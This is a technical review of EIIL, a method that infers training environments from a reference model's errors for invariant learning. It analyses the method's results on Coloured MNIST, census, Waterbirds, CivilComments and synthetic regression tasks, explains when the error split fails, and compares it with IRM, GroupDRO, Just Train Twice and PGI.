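Creager and colleagues tested the method on the standard version of the task, with 25% label noise. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the accuracy over ten runs.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.3 ± 0.1 | 13.8 ± 0.6 |
| Hand-coded colour classifier | 85.0 ± 0.1 | 10.1 ± 0.2 |
| IRM, supplied environments | 71.1 ± 0.8 | 65.5 ± 2.3 |
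| EIIL, ERM reference model | 73.7 ± 0.5 | 68.4 ± 2.7 |
| EIIL, hand-coded colour reference model | 75.9 ± 0.4 | 68.0 ± 1.2 |
| EIIL, binning heuristic | 73.9 ± 0.5 | 69.0 ± 1.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 75.3 ± 0.1 | 72.6 ± 0.6 |

EIIL raised test accuracy from 13.8% to 68.4% without any environment labels. The hand-coded colour classifier fits the assumption of Proposition 1 exactly, yet using it as the reference model gave no better result than using ERM. On this task, ERM is close enough to a colour-only model to serve as the reference model. Its test accuracy is 3.7 points higher than a colour-only model's, so their predictions must differ on at least 3.7% of the test images.

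The greyscale network cannot use colour, so its test accuracy of 72.6% is a realistic target. EIIL falls about four points short. Some of this shortfall probably comes from EIIL still using colour, because its accuracy drops by 5.3 points between training and test, compared with 2.7 for the greyscale network.

The paper emphasizes that EIIL beat IRM with the supplied environments by 2.9 points. With ten runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 1.1 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The lead is still small, and it would shrink to 1.5 points against the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues had reported for IRM. Creager and colleagues used the published IRM settings without further tuning, so the inferred environments did not benefit from specially chosen settings. Creager's thesis repeats these figures and is not a separate replication.

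Creager and colleagues also tried other methods that don't use environment labels. Adversarially reweighted learning reached 20.7 ± 0.9% at test. GEORGE (Sohoni and colleagues, 2020), which clusters a reference model's outputs within each class and passes the clusters to GroupDRO as groups, reached 12.8 ± 2.0%. Creager and colleagues suspect that GEORGE failed because each of its groups contains only one class, while the best environments here contain both. This can't be the whole explanation, because the groups that Sagawa and colleagues use successfully with GroupDRO also contain one class each. The clusters may not have separated the images with misleading colours from the rest.

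Learning from Failure (Nam et al., 2020) trains a biased and a debiased model together and gives more weight to examples on which the biased model does badly. With its default setting, it reached 90.0 ± 0.3% accuracy at test, far above the 75% that shape allows, but only 15.0 ± 0.1% in training. It had learned to predict the opposite of the colour, which happens to work on the test set. Giving too much weight to the examples that colour mispredicts would produce this result. At 5.7 times the normal weight, colour becomes uninformative, and beyond 17 times, the opposite of the colour predicts the label better than shape does. With a different setting, the method reached 30.6 ± 1.0%. High test accuracy on Coloured MNIST is therefore not enough to show that a classifier ignores colour, and one should check that its training accuracy is also close to 75%.

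### Regrouping by hand

EIIL's result depends on the choice of split and on how well the inference step finds it. *Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Mishra and Liu, 2022) isolates the effect of the choice of split by making the split by hand.

The images in this experiment were MNIST digits pasted onto backgrounds from CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs. The task was to recognize all ten digits. Each digit was paired with one of ten background pictures, but a different background replaced the paired one in about 1% of the images in the first training environment and 2% in the second. Each environment contained 25,000 images. In the test set, every digit appeared on a background that it had never had in training.

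In experiment A, they trained IRM on these two environments. In experiment B, they used the same images but put all those with replaced backgrounds into one environment. This is the agreement split, made with knowledge of the backgrounds and without a reference model. IRM's test accuracy was much higher in experiment B. (They show the accuracies in a chart, without exact figures.)

The original environments differ little, since the background matches the digit in 99% of the images in one and 98% in the other. After regrouping, these figures become 100% and 0%. The second environment then contains only about 750 images, but that was enough for a clear improvement. The result suggests that the benefit extends beyond two classes. Creager and colleagues claim the same for their proposition, but they prove only the binary case.

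### Later replication

*Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (Alesiani, Yu and Niepert, 2023) repeated the comparison on Coloured MNIST as part of a study of IRM on environments that arrive one after another. Over ten runs, IRM's test accuracy was 67.5 ± 2.0% with the supplied environments and 68.0 ± 3.0% with EIIL's, a difference of less than half its standard error. A variational form of IRM, which learns a probability distribution over the network's weights, improved from 66.6 ± 2.7% to 68.4 ± 1.1%, or by about two standard errors.

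The replication therefore confirms that inferred environments can replace the supplied ones on this task. It gives little support to the claim that they are better, at least with ordinary IRM. On Coloured MNIST, the supplied environments already bring IRM within several points of the greyscale network, so there is little room for improvement, even from a split with 150 times the penalty.

Alesiani and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which all the training images came from a single environment where colour matched the label 90% of the time. Ordinary IRM then has no second environment to compare it with. They varied the number of training images and did five runs for each number.

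| Training images | IRM without inference, test accuracy (%) | IRM with EIIL, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.5 ± 1.7 | 12.7 ± 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 12.7 ± 0.9 | 27.8 ± 2.8 |
| 5,000 | 10.5 ± 1.1 | 29.6 ± 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 10.1 ± 0.5 | 42.9 ± 3.9 |
| 20,000 | 10.1 ± 0.2 | 57.4 ± 2.2 |
| 50,000 | 9.7 ± 0.4 | 67.2 ± 1.2 |

With 50,000 images, EIIL did almost as well as it had on the data pooled from two environments. This is better evidence for the method than its small lead over IRM, because it shows that the original data can come from a single environment if it includes enough exceptions to the spurious pattern.

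With 1,000 images, EIIL did not help. Only about 100 of them have a misleading colour, few enough for the invariant learner to memorize easily. The reference model may also memorize some of them. It would then classify those images correctly, and the error split would put them in the wrong environment. IRM without environment inference probably memorized about a third of the images with a misleading colour, since it reached 93.7% training accuracy on 1,000 images and colour alone allows only 90%.

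## What happens when the reference model has not learned the spurious feature

The argument for the error split assumes that the reference model relies on the spurious feature. The inference step does not check this and returns two environments whatever the model has learned. If the model relies on the invariant feature instead, the procedure leads the invariant learner to discard that feature and keep the spurious one. The split can also reflect a mixture of the two features, or carry no information about either.

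### A reference model that uses the invariant feature

Coloured MNIST shows the problem if its label noise is reduced from 25% to 5% and the colours follow the final label as before. Shape then matches the final label 95% of the time, while colour still matches it 85% of the time on the pooled data. The odds of a match are 19 to 1 for shape and 5.7 to 1 for colour, so shape is the more reliable predictor whenever the two disagree. ERM therefore learns to predict by shape, and colour affects only its confidence. It should be right about 95% of the time at test, so its predictions don't need correcting for colour.

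If this model becomes the reference model, the images it gets wrong are the ones whose labels the noise flipped. The error split puts these 2,500 images in one environment and the remaining 47,500 in the other.

| | Environment 1 (reference right) | Environment 2 (reference wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the training images | 95% | 5% |
| Shape matches the label | 100% | 0% |
| Colour matches the label | 85% | 85% |

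Colour therefore satisfies the environment invariance constraint, and shape violates it as strongly as any feature can. The table is the same as the one for the standard task, but with colour and shape swapped.

An invariant learner should now rely on colour. IRM weights the two environments equally, which exactly cancels shape's 19 to 1 advantage, just as it cancelled colour's advantage in the standard task. A calibrated colour classifier has a summed loss of about 0.85 and no IRMv1 penalty, compared with a loss of about 3.05 and a penalty of about 7.8 for a calibrated shape classifier. Colour gives the lowest objective value for every penalty weight $\lambda$, including zero, so tuning $\lambda$ cannot help. Colour matches the label 10% of the time in the test environment, so EIIL's accuracy there should be about 10%, while plain ERM's would be about 95%.

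### The label-noise sweep

Creager and colleagues ran this kind of experiment. They varied the label noise on Coloured MNIST in order to control which feature ERM would learn, and compared EIIL with ERM and with IRM on the supplied environments. They present the accuracies in a chart and describe three ranges:

- Above 20% noise, EIIL matches or beats IRM.
- Between 10% and 20%, EIIL does worse than IRM and better than ERM.
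- Below 10%, ERM does well and EIIL fails.

They also repeated the sweep with the hand-coded colour classifier as the reference model, and EIIL then did well at every noise level. The data, the inference step and the invariant learner were the same in both versions, so the failure at low noise must come from the reference model. At 5% noise, splitting the data by a colour classifier's errors gives one environment where colour always matches the label and another where it never does. Shape matches the label 95% of the time in both, so the learner should keep shape.

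Mishra and Liu found a similar failure on their digits with photographic backgrounds. In one version, they replaced the usual background in 10% of the images in the first training environment and 20% in the second, up from 1% and 2% in the version described earlier. ERM then trains on each digit against many backgrounds, so it can learn the digit's shape. ERM had the best test accuracy of the methods compared, and EIIL did worse than IRM with the supplied environments. They attribute EIIL's result to a reference model that is very far from using only the background.

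That result also shows that the failure does not require label noise. Mishra and Liu did not flip any labels, so a model that read every digit correctly would make no errors. A real network would misread some of the harder digits, and splitting the data by those errors makes shape look unreliable.

### A reference model that uses both features

Real classifiers usually rely on several features at once. What matters for the split is which examples such a model gets wrong.

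Take a model that adds up the evidence from shape and colour, as the best classifier for the pooled data does. Its log-odds are

$$f = a_v s_v + a_z s_z,$$

where $s_v$ and $s_z$ are $+1$ or $-1$ according to the class that shape and colour suggest, and $a_v$ and $a_z$ are positive weights. If the features agree, both terms have the same sign. If they disagree, $f$ takes the sign of the term with the larger weight. The model's predictions are therefore the same as those of a model using only the stronger feature, even if the other weight is nearly as large. Since the exact maximum of the penalty depends only on which predictions are wrong, the split follows the stronger feature completely.

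This predicts an abrupt switch. On Coloured MNIST the calibrated weights are equal when shape and colour are equally reliable, at 15% label noise.

| Label noise | Shape matches | Colour matches | Reference errors follow | Predicted test accuracy of ERM | Predicted test accuracy of EIIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 85% | Shape | 95% | 10% |
| 10% | 90% | 85% | Shape | 90% | 10% |
| 15% | 85% | 85% | Neither in particular | Undetermined | Undetermined |
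| 20% | 80% | 85% | Colour | 10% | 80% |
| 25% | 75% | 85% | Colour | 10% | 75% |

The observed ranges fit the prediction well. The script that Creager published for the sweep tests noise levels from 0% to 45% in steps of five points, with ten runs at each. The only level it tests between 10% and 20% is 15%, where the prediction is undetermined. The intermediate range in the chart may reflect this one level and the lines that connect it to its neighbours, so it does not establish a gradual transition.

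At 15% noise, a reference model that breaks ties at random produces a mixed split, in which shape and colour each match the label for 92.5% of its correct predictions and 42.5% of its errors. Both features violate the constraint to the same degree, so the environments provide no basis for preferring either.

EIIL nevertheless did better than ERM there, which may be because networks misidentify some digits. The greyscale network's test accuracy on the standard task was 72.6%, where identifying every digit correctly would give 75%, which implies that it misidentified about 5% of them. At the same error rate and 15% label noise, the network's identification of the shape would match the label only 81.6% of the time, slightly less often than colour does. The reference model would then rely more on colour, which is what EIIL needs. On this estimate, the reference model would rely more on shape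 only when label noise is below about 11%. The threshold is probably somewhat higher, since networks should misidentify fewer digits when the labels are cleaner.

The two-feature model also makes the split look cleaner than it is. A real network's confidence in a shape varies from image to image, so colour may be decisive for unclear digits and shape for clear ones. Creager and colleagues therefore make weaker claims about mixed reference models than about purely spurious ones. They point to Waterbirds as a case where the inferred environments were still useful, but note that such a split is not guaranteed to violate the constraint maximally.

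### Mixed reference models in regression

In regression there is no threshold that turns a small difference in weights into a different prediction, so the effect of mixing is gradual. Creager and colleagues studied this on artificial data adapted from Arjovsky and colleagues. Each input consists of five causal features $v$ and five non-causal features $z$, which they generated one component at a time by

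$$v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 25), \qquad y = v + \varepsilon_y, \qquad z = y + \varepsilon_z,$$

where $\varepsilon_y$ has standard deviation $e$, which depends on the environment, and $\varepsilon_z$ has standard deviation 1. The target is the sum of the five $y$ values. The correct solution gives every causal feature a weight of 1 and every non-causal feature a weight of 0. The table gives the mean squared deviation from these weights, with standard deviations over five runs.

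| Method | Error in the causal weights | Error in the non-causal weights |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.827 ± 0.185 | 0.824 ± 0.013 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.756 ± 0.378 |
| IRM, supplied environments | 0.666 ± 0.073 | 0.644 ± 0.061 |
| EIIL | 0.148 ± 0.185 | 0.145 ± 0.177 |

Invariant causal prediction is an older method that uses statistical tests to look for sets of features whose relation to the target is stable across environments. Its causal error of exactly 1 means that it gave the causal features no weight in any run.

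EIIL came much closer to the correct weights than the other methods, but its standard deviation exceeds its mean, so its results must have varied widely between runs. The comparison with ERM is also uneven. Mishra and Liu point out that the original code trained ERM on all three environments ($e$ = 0.2, 2 and 5), but trained IRM and EIIL on only the first two and used the third to choose the penalty strength.

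The effect of this choice follows from the equations. If $s^2$ is the average variance of $\varepsilon_y$ in the training data, least squares gives $z$ a weight of $s^2/(1+s^2)$ and $v$ a weight of $1/(1+s^2)$. Over all three environments, $s^2$ is 9.68, the weight on $z$ is 0.906, and both errors are 0.82, as in the table. Over the first two, $s^2$ is only 2.02 and both errors would be about 0.45, so ERM would have beaten IRM with the same training data. The selection step probably hurt IRM, because the best predictor in the third environment puts 96% of its weight on $z$. EIIL's errors were still well below 0.45 after the same selection, so the uneven comparison does not fully explain its advantage.

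Creager and colleagues tested how the result depends on the reference model by replacing ERM with a hand-coded model that gives each causal feature the weight $1-\alpha$ and each non-causal feature the weight $\alpha$. They varied $\alpha$ from 0 (only causal features) to 1 (only non-causal features). EIIL found useful environments only at high values of $\alpha$, a range that includes the ERM model in this experiment ($\alpha \approx 0.91$).

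The reference model's residual, the difference between the target and its prediction, explains this pattern. For one component, substituting the equations above gives

$$y - (1-\alpha)v - \alpha z = (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon_y - \alpha\,\varepsilon_z.$$

Each example's contribution to the penalty is proportional to its residual, so the noise that makes up most of the residual also largely determines the split. At $\alpha = 1$ the residual is only $\varepsilon_z$, the noise between the target and the non-causal feature. Splitting on it changes the relation between $z$ and $y$ and leaves the relation between $v$ and $y$ nearly unchanged. At $\alpha = 0$ the residual is $\varepsilon_y$, and splitting on it instead makes the causal relation between $v$ and $y$ unstable. With noise averaged over the two environments that EIIL uses, $\varepsilon_z$ accounts for 8% of the residual variance at $\alpha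 = 0.3$, 33% at 0.5, 73% at 0.7 and 98% at 0.9. A model that weights both kinds of feature equally therefore produces a split that mostly reflects $\varepsilon_y$.

Mishra and Liu later ran EIIL three times on each of eight other versions of this artificial task, which Arjovsky and colleagues had designed, and used a separate environment for selection. EIIL had lower causal error than IRM in only one version, and higher prediction error than ERM in the test environment in five.

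The two simplest versions, which have no hidden variables and no mixing of the input coordinates, fit the explanation above. ERM's causal errors there were 0.11 and 0.44, which correspond to weights of about 0.33 and 0.66 on the non-causal features. EIIL barely improved on ERM, with errors of 0.12 and 0.40. IRM with the supplied environments reached 0.01 and 0.25. EIIL's large advantage in the original experiment thus depended on data that made ERM rely almost entirely on the non-causal features.

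### A reference model that fits every training example

A large network can memorize its training set. It then makes no errors, and the error split has nothing to separate.

With two classes, the derivative $g_i$ of an example's loss is negative for every correct prediction. If the model makes no errors, the derivatives $S_1$ and $S_2$ of the two soft losses are therefore negative or zero whatever the assignment. Their sum $S$ is fixed, which gives

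$$|S_1| + |S_2| = |S|, \qquad S_1^2 + S_2^2 = S^2 - 2 S_1 S_2.$$

The objective on the left, from the published pseudocode, has the same value for every assignment, so the search cannot improve on its random start. The objective on the right, from the published code, is largest when $S_1 S_2$ is zero, which requires all the examples to be in one environment.

The outcome depends on the network's confidence. With the settings that Creager and colleagues used for Waterbirds and logits of about 5, the slope is large enough for the search to use, and it should move everything into one environment. With logits of about 10, the slope is so small that the constant in Adam's denominator dominates. Each unknown $u_i$ typically starts at around 1 in size and moves by only about 0.001 in 20,000 steps, so the search ends with the random split it started from. Neither outcome helps the invariant learner,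 because one leaves an environment empty and the other produces environments that don't differ systematically.

A reference model that misclassifies only a few examples can also cause trouble. If a network gets ten of the 4,795 Waterbirds training photographs wrong, weighting the environments equally gives each of the ten about 480 times the weight of each photograph it gets right. The ten may just be unusual or badly cropped birds. The training set has 240 photographs whose background does not match the bird (184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land), and nearly all of them would be in the environment of correctly classified photographs.

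On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues found that EIIL worked better when they trained the reference model for one epoch than for longer. They do not report accuracies for the longer runs. They suspect that ERM first learns features that are easy to compute, such as the background, and so makes more systematic errors early in training. They add that the signal for the inference step weakens as the reference model improves.

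The derivation supports the second part of this explanation and shows how far the weakening can go. The paper's ERM baseline, trained for 300 epochs, fitted every training photograph. A reference model trained to that point would give the search no errors to work with, even if it still relied on the background for new photographs. The better result with one epoch does not settle whether the network learns the background first, because early stopping also prevents memorization.

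The length of training therefore matters. With too little training, the reference model may not have learned the spurious feature, and with too much, it may classify the informative exceptions correctly. Training accuracy alone is not enough to choose when to stop, because it does not show which feature the remaining errors come from.

### A reference model that has learned neither feature

At the opposite extreme, a classifier may ignore its input and always predict the same class. The error split then separates the two classes.

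This happened in the CivilComments experiment, where ordinary classifiers do poorly on comments that mention certain identity groups. Creager and colleagues treated the reference model's settings as part of the method's hyperparameters. They searched over 16 combinations of two learning rates, two optimizers, two learning-rate schedules, and gradient clipping on or off, and chose the one whose final model had the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. The reference model they selected was a constant classifier, and they acknowledge that EIIL then amounts to GroupDRO with the class labels as environments.

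| Method | Average test accuracy (%) | Worst-group test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.0 ± 0.4 | 61.6 ± 1.3 |
| EIIL (constant reference model) | 90.5 ± 0.2 | 67.0 ± 2.4 |
| GroupDRO with identity information | 89.0 ± 0.3 | 69.8 ± 2.4 |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 5.4 points, about two-thirds of the gain from GroupDRO with identity information. GroupDRO used two environments, one for comments that mention any of eight identity groups and one for the rest. Dividing comments more finely by combinations of groups did not significantly improve accuracy.

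The gain probably comes from balancing the classes. Most comments in the dataset are not toxic, so ERM can achieve high average accuracy while missing many toxic ones. GroupDRO with the two classes as groups puts more weight on whichever class has the higher loss. It does not require invariance, which no feature could satisfy across a split by class. The gain cannot come from discovering a spurious feature, because the reference model had not learned any feature.

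The same split would not help on Coloured MNIST. Its two classes are almost the same size, and colour matches the label 85% of the time in each, so balancing them would still leave colour a better predictor than digit shape. The improvement on CivilComments came from correcting for unequal classes, which requires neither a reference model nor an inference step.

The search covered reference models trained with many different settings, and the one that had learned nothing gave the best worst-group accuracy on the validation data. On this dataset, environments inferred from a trained classifier's errors were no better than those based on the class labels, at least with the settings in the search. All the methods in the table used group information to choose their hyperparameters. Creager and colleagues call the results optimistic because validation data with this information are usually unavailable.

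### Which feature the method treats as spurious

EIIL treats whatever the reference model relies on as spurious. With two features and a reference model trained by ERM, it therefore discards the better predictor and keeps the weaker one. We cannot tell from the training data alone whether this is the right choice.

In version A of Coloured MNIST, colour matches the label 85% of the time in the pooled data and shape matches it 75% of the time. In version B, the percentages are swapped. The joint distribution of features and labels is the same in both versions, apart from the names of the features.

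| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable feature in training | Colour | Shape |
| Training accuracy of ERM | 85% | 85% |
| Training accuracy of EIIL | 75% | 75% |
| Feature that EIIL keeps | Shape | Colour |
| Test accuracy of ERM | 10% | 85% |
| Test accuracy of EIIL | 75% | 10% |

These accuracies are for ideal classifiers, with colour matching the label 10% of the time at test, as before. The two versions have the same training accuracies and the same inferred environment sizes, so someone who sees only the training results cannot tell them apart. Training accuracy drops ten points from ERM to EIIL in both, but the drop indicates success in version A and failure in version B.

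The method therefore needs an assumption about which feature is the better predictor. Mishra and Liu state one in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. With $X$ for the causal feature, $Z$ for the spurious one and $Y$ for the label, they assume that

$$I(Y; Z) > I(Y; X) > 0$$

in the training data. In words, both features are informative, and the spurious one is more so. They concede that this may be hard to check in practice, especially for images, where nobody has measured the features separately. The abstract of Creager's thesis contains a similar condition, since it proposes to exploit standard training "insofar as" such training tends to learn spurious features.

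Creager and colleagues suggest getting the missing information from validation data that resemble the expected change in conditions. One would then choose a reference model whose accuracy drops sharply between training and validation. In the example, ERM's accuracy would fall from 85% to about 10% on shifted data in version A and stay at 85% in version B, so even a small shifted sample would show whether to use EIIL. The pooled training data cannot replace such a sample. *ZIN* (2022), which covers EIIL as a special case, proves more general conditions for identifying the invariant features.

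## Training on the inferred environments, and the measured gains

For the second stage, Creager and colleagues used IRM on Coloured MNIST and on a census task, and GroupDRO on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

### IRM and GroupDRO on an inferred split

IRM usually begins with an annealing period, in which the network trains for several hundred steps before the IRMv1 penalty takes effect. This is probably because a strong penalty at the start could hold the network near a useless solution, in which it outputs zero for every image. One example's contribution to the penalty is $(\sigma(f_i) - y_i) f_i$, which is zero whenever the output $f_i$ is zero, so such a network has no penalty in any environment. On the census task, Creager and colleagues found the results somewhat sensitive to the number of steps with the penalty, so they applied it only during the last 500.

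The choice of environments matters even during annealing, before the penalty begins. The supplied environments of Coloured MNIST contain 25,000 images each, so IRM without the penalty is equivalent to ERM. The network first learns colour, and the penalty then has to undo this. In an agreement split, weighting the environments equally cancels colour's advantage, so the network should learn shape during annealing.

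GroupDRO gives more weight to whichever environment currently has the higher loss, and uses no invariance penalty. In an ideal agreement split of Coloured MNIST, a calibrated colour classifier has a loss of 1.90 in the environment where colour is always wrong, while the shape classifier has a loss of 0.56 in both environments. No classifier based on these two features has a worst-case loss below 0.56, because the larger of two losses is never below their average and the shape classifier already has the lowest possible average.

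### How much reweighting does alone

IRM on an inferred split therefore combines two effects, the equal weighting of the environments and the penalty. The weighting is easy to calculate for any reference model. If the model misclassifies a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training data, each error has

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

times the weight of a correct prediction. For the colour classifier, this is the ratio of 5.7 found earlier. Whatever the value of $\varepsilon$, the reference model is right exactly half the time in the weighted data. With two classes of similar size, its predictions are then no better than guessing. (AdaBoost, a standard algorithm for combining weak classifiers, reweights its training data in the same way after its first round.)

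Just Train Twice, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues published in 2021, uses only this effect. It splits the data by the errors of an ERM model and trains a new classifier on

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}} \ell_i \; + \; r \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{errors}} \ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $r$ is a fixed weight. With $r = (1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, this is the same as EIIL with IRM and a penalty weight of zero, apart from an overall scale factor. In Just Train Twice, however, $r$ is a hyperparameter, and choosing it requires validation data with subgroup labels. EIIL's weighting follows from the sizes of the environments. The free choice of $r$ can correct for a poor split, but too large a value makes the classifier predict the opposite of the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues describe the similarity but do not compare the two methods' accuracies.

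Mishra and Liu tested equal weighting by training an ordinary classifier, without a penalty, and giving the two inferred environments equal total weight. The splits came from their repeated version of the inference step. They write that this classifier "surprisingly matched" IRM, but they show the accuracies only in a chart and leave the explanation to future work. The calculation above makes the result less surprising on Coloured MNIST, where the right weighting is enough on its own in the ideal case.

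The ten-class task needs a different explanation. When about 1.5% of the images have a replaced background, a perfect agreement split gives each of them about 66 times the weight of an ordinary image. The usual background then matches the digit half the time, still far above the 10% expected by chance, so it remains useful for prediction. But the images with replaced backgrounds now carry enough weight that a network has to learn the digit's shape, which is always right because the dataset has no label noise.

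### The census task

Creager and colleagues tested the two effects separately on Adult-Confounded, a dataset they built from 48,842 records of the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They resampled the records so that a person's subgroup (one of four, defined by sex and by whether the person is Black) strongly predicts the label in training, and the relationship reverses at test.

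| Subgroup | High earners, original training data | High earners, new training data | High earners, new test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Black men | 31% | 94% | 6% |
| Non-Black women | 11% | 6% | 94% |
| Black men | 19% | 94% | 6% |
| Black women | 6% | 6% | 94% |

In the resampled data, the figures are the same for Black and non-Black people of the same sex, so the task has one binary spurious feature, sex. It matches the label 94% of the time in training and 6% at test.

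All the methods used a small network with two hidden layers, and EIIL used IRM in its second stage. Test accuracy was 31.1 ± 4.4% for ERM, 61.3 ± 1.7% for adversarially reweighted learning, and 78.8 ± 1.4% for EIIL. EIIL's predicted probabilities were also better calibrated on the test data than those of adversarially reweighted learning. Its calibration curves for the four subgroups were closer together, though still noisy.

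Another experiment removed one part of EIIL at a time. Its results for the full method differ slightly from those above. The last two columns below are not in the paper. They follow from the training and test accuracies, assuming that a classifier's accuracy on each kind of record is the same in both datasets.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy where sex matches the label (%) | Accuracy where it does not (%) |
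|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 68.7 ± 1.7 | 79.8 ± 1.1 | 68 | 81 |
| EIIL without the penalty | 78.6 ± 2.0 | 69.2 ± 2.8 | 79 | 69 |
| IRM with random environments | 94.7 ± 0.1 | 17.6 ± 1.6 | 100 | 12 |

With random environments, which provide neither useful weights nor a useful contrast, the classifier relies almost entirely on sex. Using the inferred environments without the penalty raises test accuracy by 51.6 points, and adding the penalty raises it by another 10.6. Most of the gain therefore comes from reweighting. Creager and colleagues conclude that both parts are needed for the best result.

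The training accuracies make the penalty's contribution less clear. Test accuracy is 11.1 points higher than training accuracy with the penalty and 9.4 points lower without it, but the average of the two is almost the same, 74.3% with the penalty and 73.9% without. So the penalty seems to have moved the classifier from relying slightly on the training correlation with sex to relying slightly on the reverse correlation, without making it better overall. The correlation is reversed at test, so this change raises test accuracy, as it did for Learning from Failure on Coloured MNIST.

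Another possible explanation is that the resampling also changes the overall share of high earners between training and test, because the census data contain more men than women. A classifier that leans towards one class could gain from that change without using sex at all. Accuracies for each subgroup and label would settle the question, but Creager and colleagues do not report them.

### Waterbirds

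Creager and colleagues used Waterbirds to test whether EIIL also works on photographs, where the reference model uses a mixture of features. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, and the 240 photographs with a mismatched background. They inferred environments from a reference model trained for one epoch, then used GroupDRO on those environments to train a ResNet-50, a standard image network, for 300 epochs from pretrained weights. They compared this model with ERM and with GroupDRO on the four true groups.

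| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Average test accuracy (%) | Worst-group test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 100.0 | 97.3 | 60.3 |
| EIIL | 99.6 | 96.9 | 78.7 |
| GroupDRO, true groups | 99.1 | 96.6 | 84.6 |

EIIL raised worst-group accuracy by 18.4 points, about three-quarters of the gain from knowing the groups, while average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. The paper gives no standard deviations for these figures, but the gain is large. The average barely reflects accuracy on the rare groups. If all four groups counted equally, ERM's average could not exceed about 90% with one group at 60.3%. Its published average is higher, so it presumably weights the groups by their frequency in training.

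The inferred environments were imperfect, though most photographs with a mismatched background ended up in the same one. Even a perfect split by whether bird and background match would put the 56 waterbirds on land together with 184 landbirds on water. GroupDRO could then lower the loss of this environment by improving mainly on the landbirds. The waterbirds on land have their own group when the true groups are used, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

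The Waterbirds and CivilComments results are evidence for the split and for adaptive reweighting, but not for the invariance penalty, since GroupDRO doesn't have one. In the 2021 paper, only the results with IRM depend on the penalty.

### Matching predictions within each class

Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*, compared several second-stage objectives on the same inferred splits. They also proposed a new one, predictive group invariance (PGI). For each class $c$, let $P_c$ be the images in the majority group, where the spurious feature is present, and $Q_c$ those in the minority group, where it is not. PGI minimizes

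$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \lambda \sum_c D_{KL}\Big( \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q_c}[p(y \mid x)] \;\Big\|\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_c}[p(y \mid x)] \Big).$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the network's predicted distribution over the classes, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The penalty pushes the network toward the same average prediction in both groups for images of the same class. It changes the network's features but not the final linear layer, so training cannot reduce the penalty by adjusting that layer alone.

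On standard Coloured MNIST, for example, a calibrated colour classifier gives label 1 an average probability of 0.85 on images with that label in the environment where colour predicts the label correctly, and 0.15 in the environment where it predicts incorrectly. The divergence is 1.21 for each class. A calibrated shape classifier gives the correct label an average probability of 0.625 in both environments, so its divergence is zero.

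Ahmed and colleagues changed the inference step too. For each class, they trained a small network to predict an example's group from the reference model's features, rather than learning a separate group assignment for each example. They regularized this network to keep it from memorizing hard examples. They paused training of the main network after one epoch to infer the split, then continued training the same network while gradually increasing the penalty, whereas EIIL starts again from fresh weights.

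They used three artificial datasets in which 80% of the training images have a colour or scene tied to their class. The remaining 20% have colours or scenes that never occur in the other 80%. One dataset contains nine coloured digits, without label noise. The other two contain nine kinds of object cut out of photographs and pasted onto coloured backgrounds or scenes. The table gives mean accuracy over five runs on images like the training set ("usual") and on images where each class has a background tied to another class ("swapped").

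| Method | Digits, usual | Digits, swapped | Objects on colours, usual | Objects on colours, swapped | Objects on scenes, usual | Objects on scenes, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.6 | 38.7 | 90.6 | 1.1 | 81.1 | 29.2 |
| IRMv1 | 99.5 | 55.2 | 91.6 | 2.1 | 80.9 | 28.8 |
| V-REx | 99.0 | 71.2 | 91.7 | 2.7 | 81.6 | 29.6 |
| GroupDRO | 89.5 | 79.2 | 43.1 | 43.2 | 76.1 | 31.8 |
| Reweighting | 98.5 | 84.9 | 42.4 | 49.1 | 81.1 | 30.4 |
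| PGI | 99.1 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 51.6 | 75.0 | 36.3 |

Reweighting, with the weight chosen on validation data, beat IRMv1 on swapped backgrounds in all three datasets, though only narrowly on scenes. Like the census experiment, this suggests that most of the gain can come from reweighting. PGI did better still, so a suitable penalty can add to that gain. On coloured backgrounds, PGI was slightly more accurate than reweighting for swapped images (51.6% compared with 49.1%) and much more accurate for usual images, where reweighting lost about half of ERM's accuracy and PGI lost 12 points.

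The design of the datasets helps to explain why IRMv1 did badly. Because the two groups share no colours, a classifier could predict the digit with near certainty from a majority-group colour and give all nine digits equal probability for any other colour. Its IRMv1 penalty would be almost zero in both groups, because rescaling its outputs barely changes the loss in the majority group, where its predictions are correct and nearly certain, and has no effect in the minority group, where its outputs are all zero. The classifier also satisfies the environment invariance constraint, which compares examples with the same representation in different environments, because no colour occurs in both. PGI compares examples with the same label and penalizes this classifier heavily. GroupDRO and V-REx also discourage it, since its loss is near zero in the majority group and about 2.2 in the minority group.

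Accuracy also depended on how well the inferred groups matched the true ones. They matched for 97% of the digits and 98% of the objects on colours, but for only 80% of the objects on scenes. Using the true groups instead raised PGI's accuracy on swapped scenes from 36.3% to 42.7%.

### How the hyperparameters were chosen

Most of these results used information that would be missing in the situations EIIL is meant for. On Adult-Confounded, Creager and colleagues tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and kept the one with the best test accuracy. They acknowledge this makes the results too optimistic, but argue that the ranking is still meaningful. The ranking is also open to doubt, because selecting on a test set with a reversed correlation favours any setting that makes the classifier predict the opposite of what sex indicated in training.

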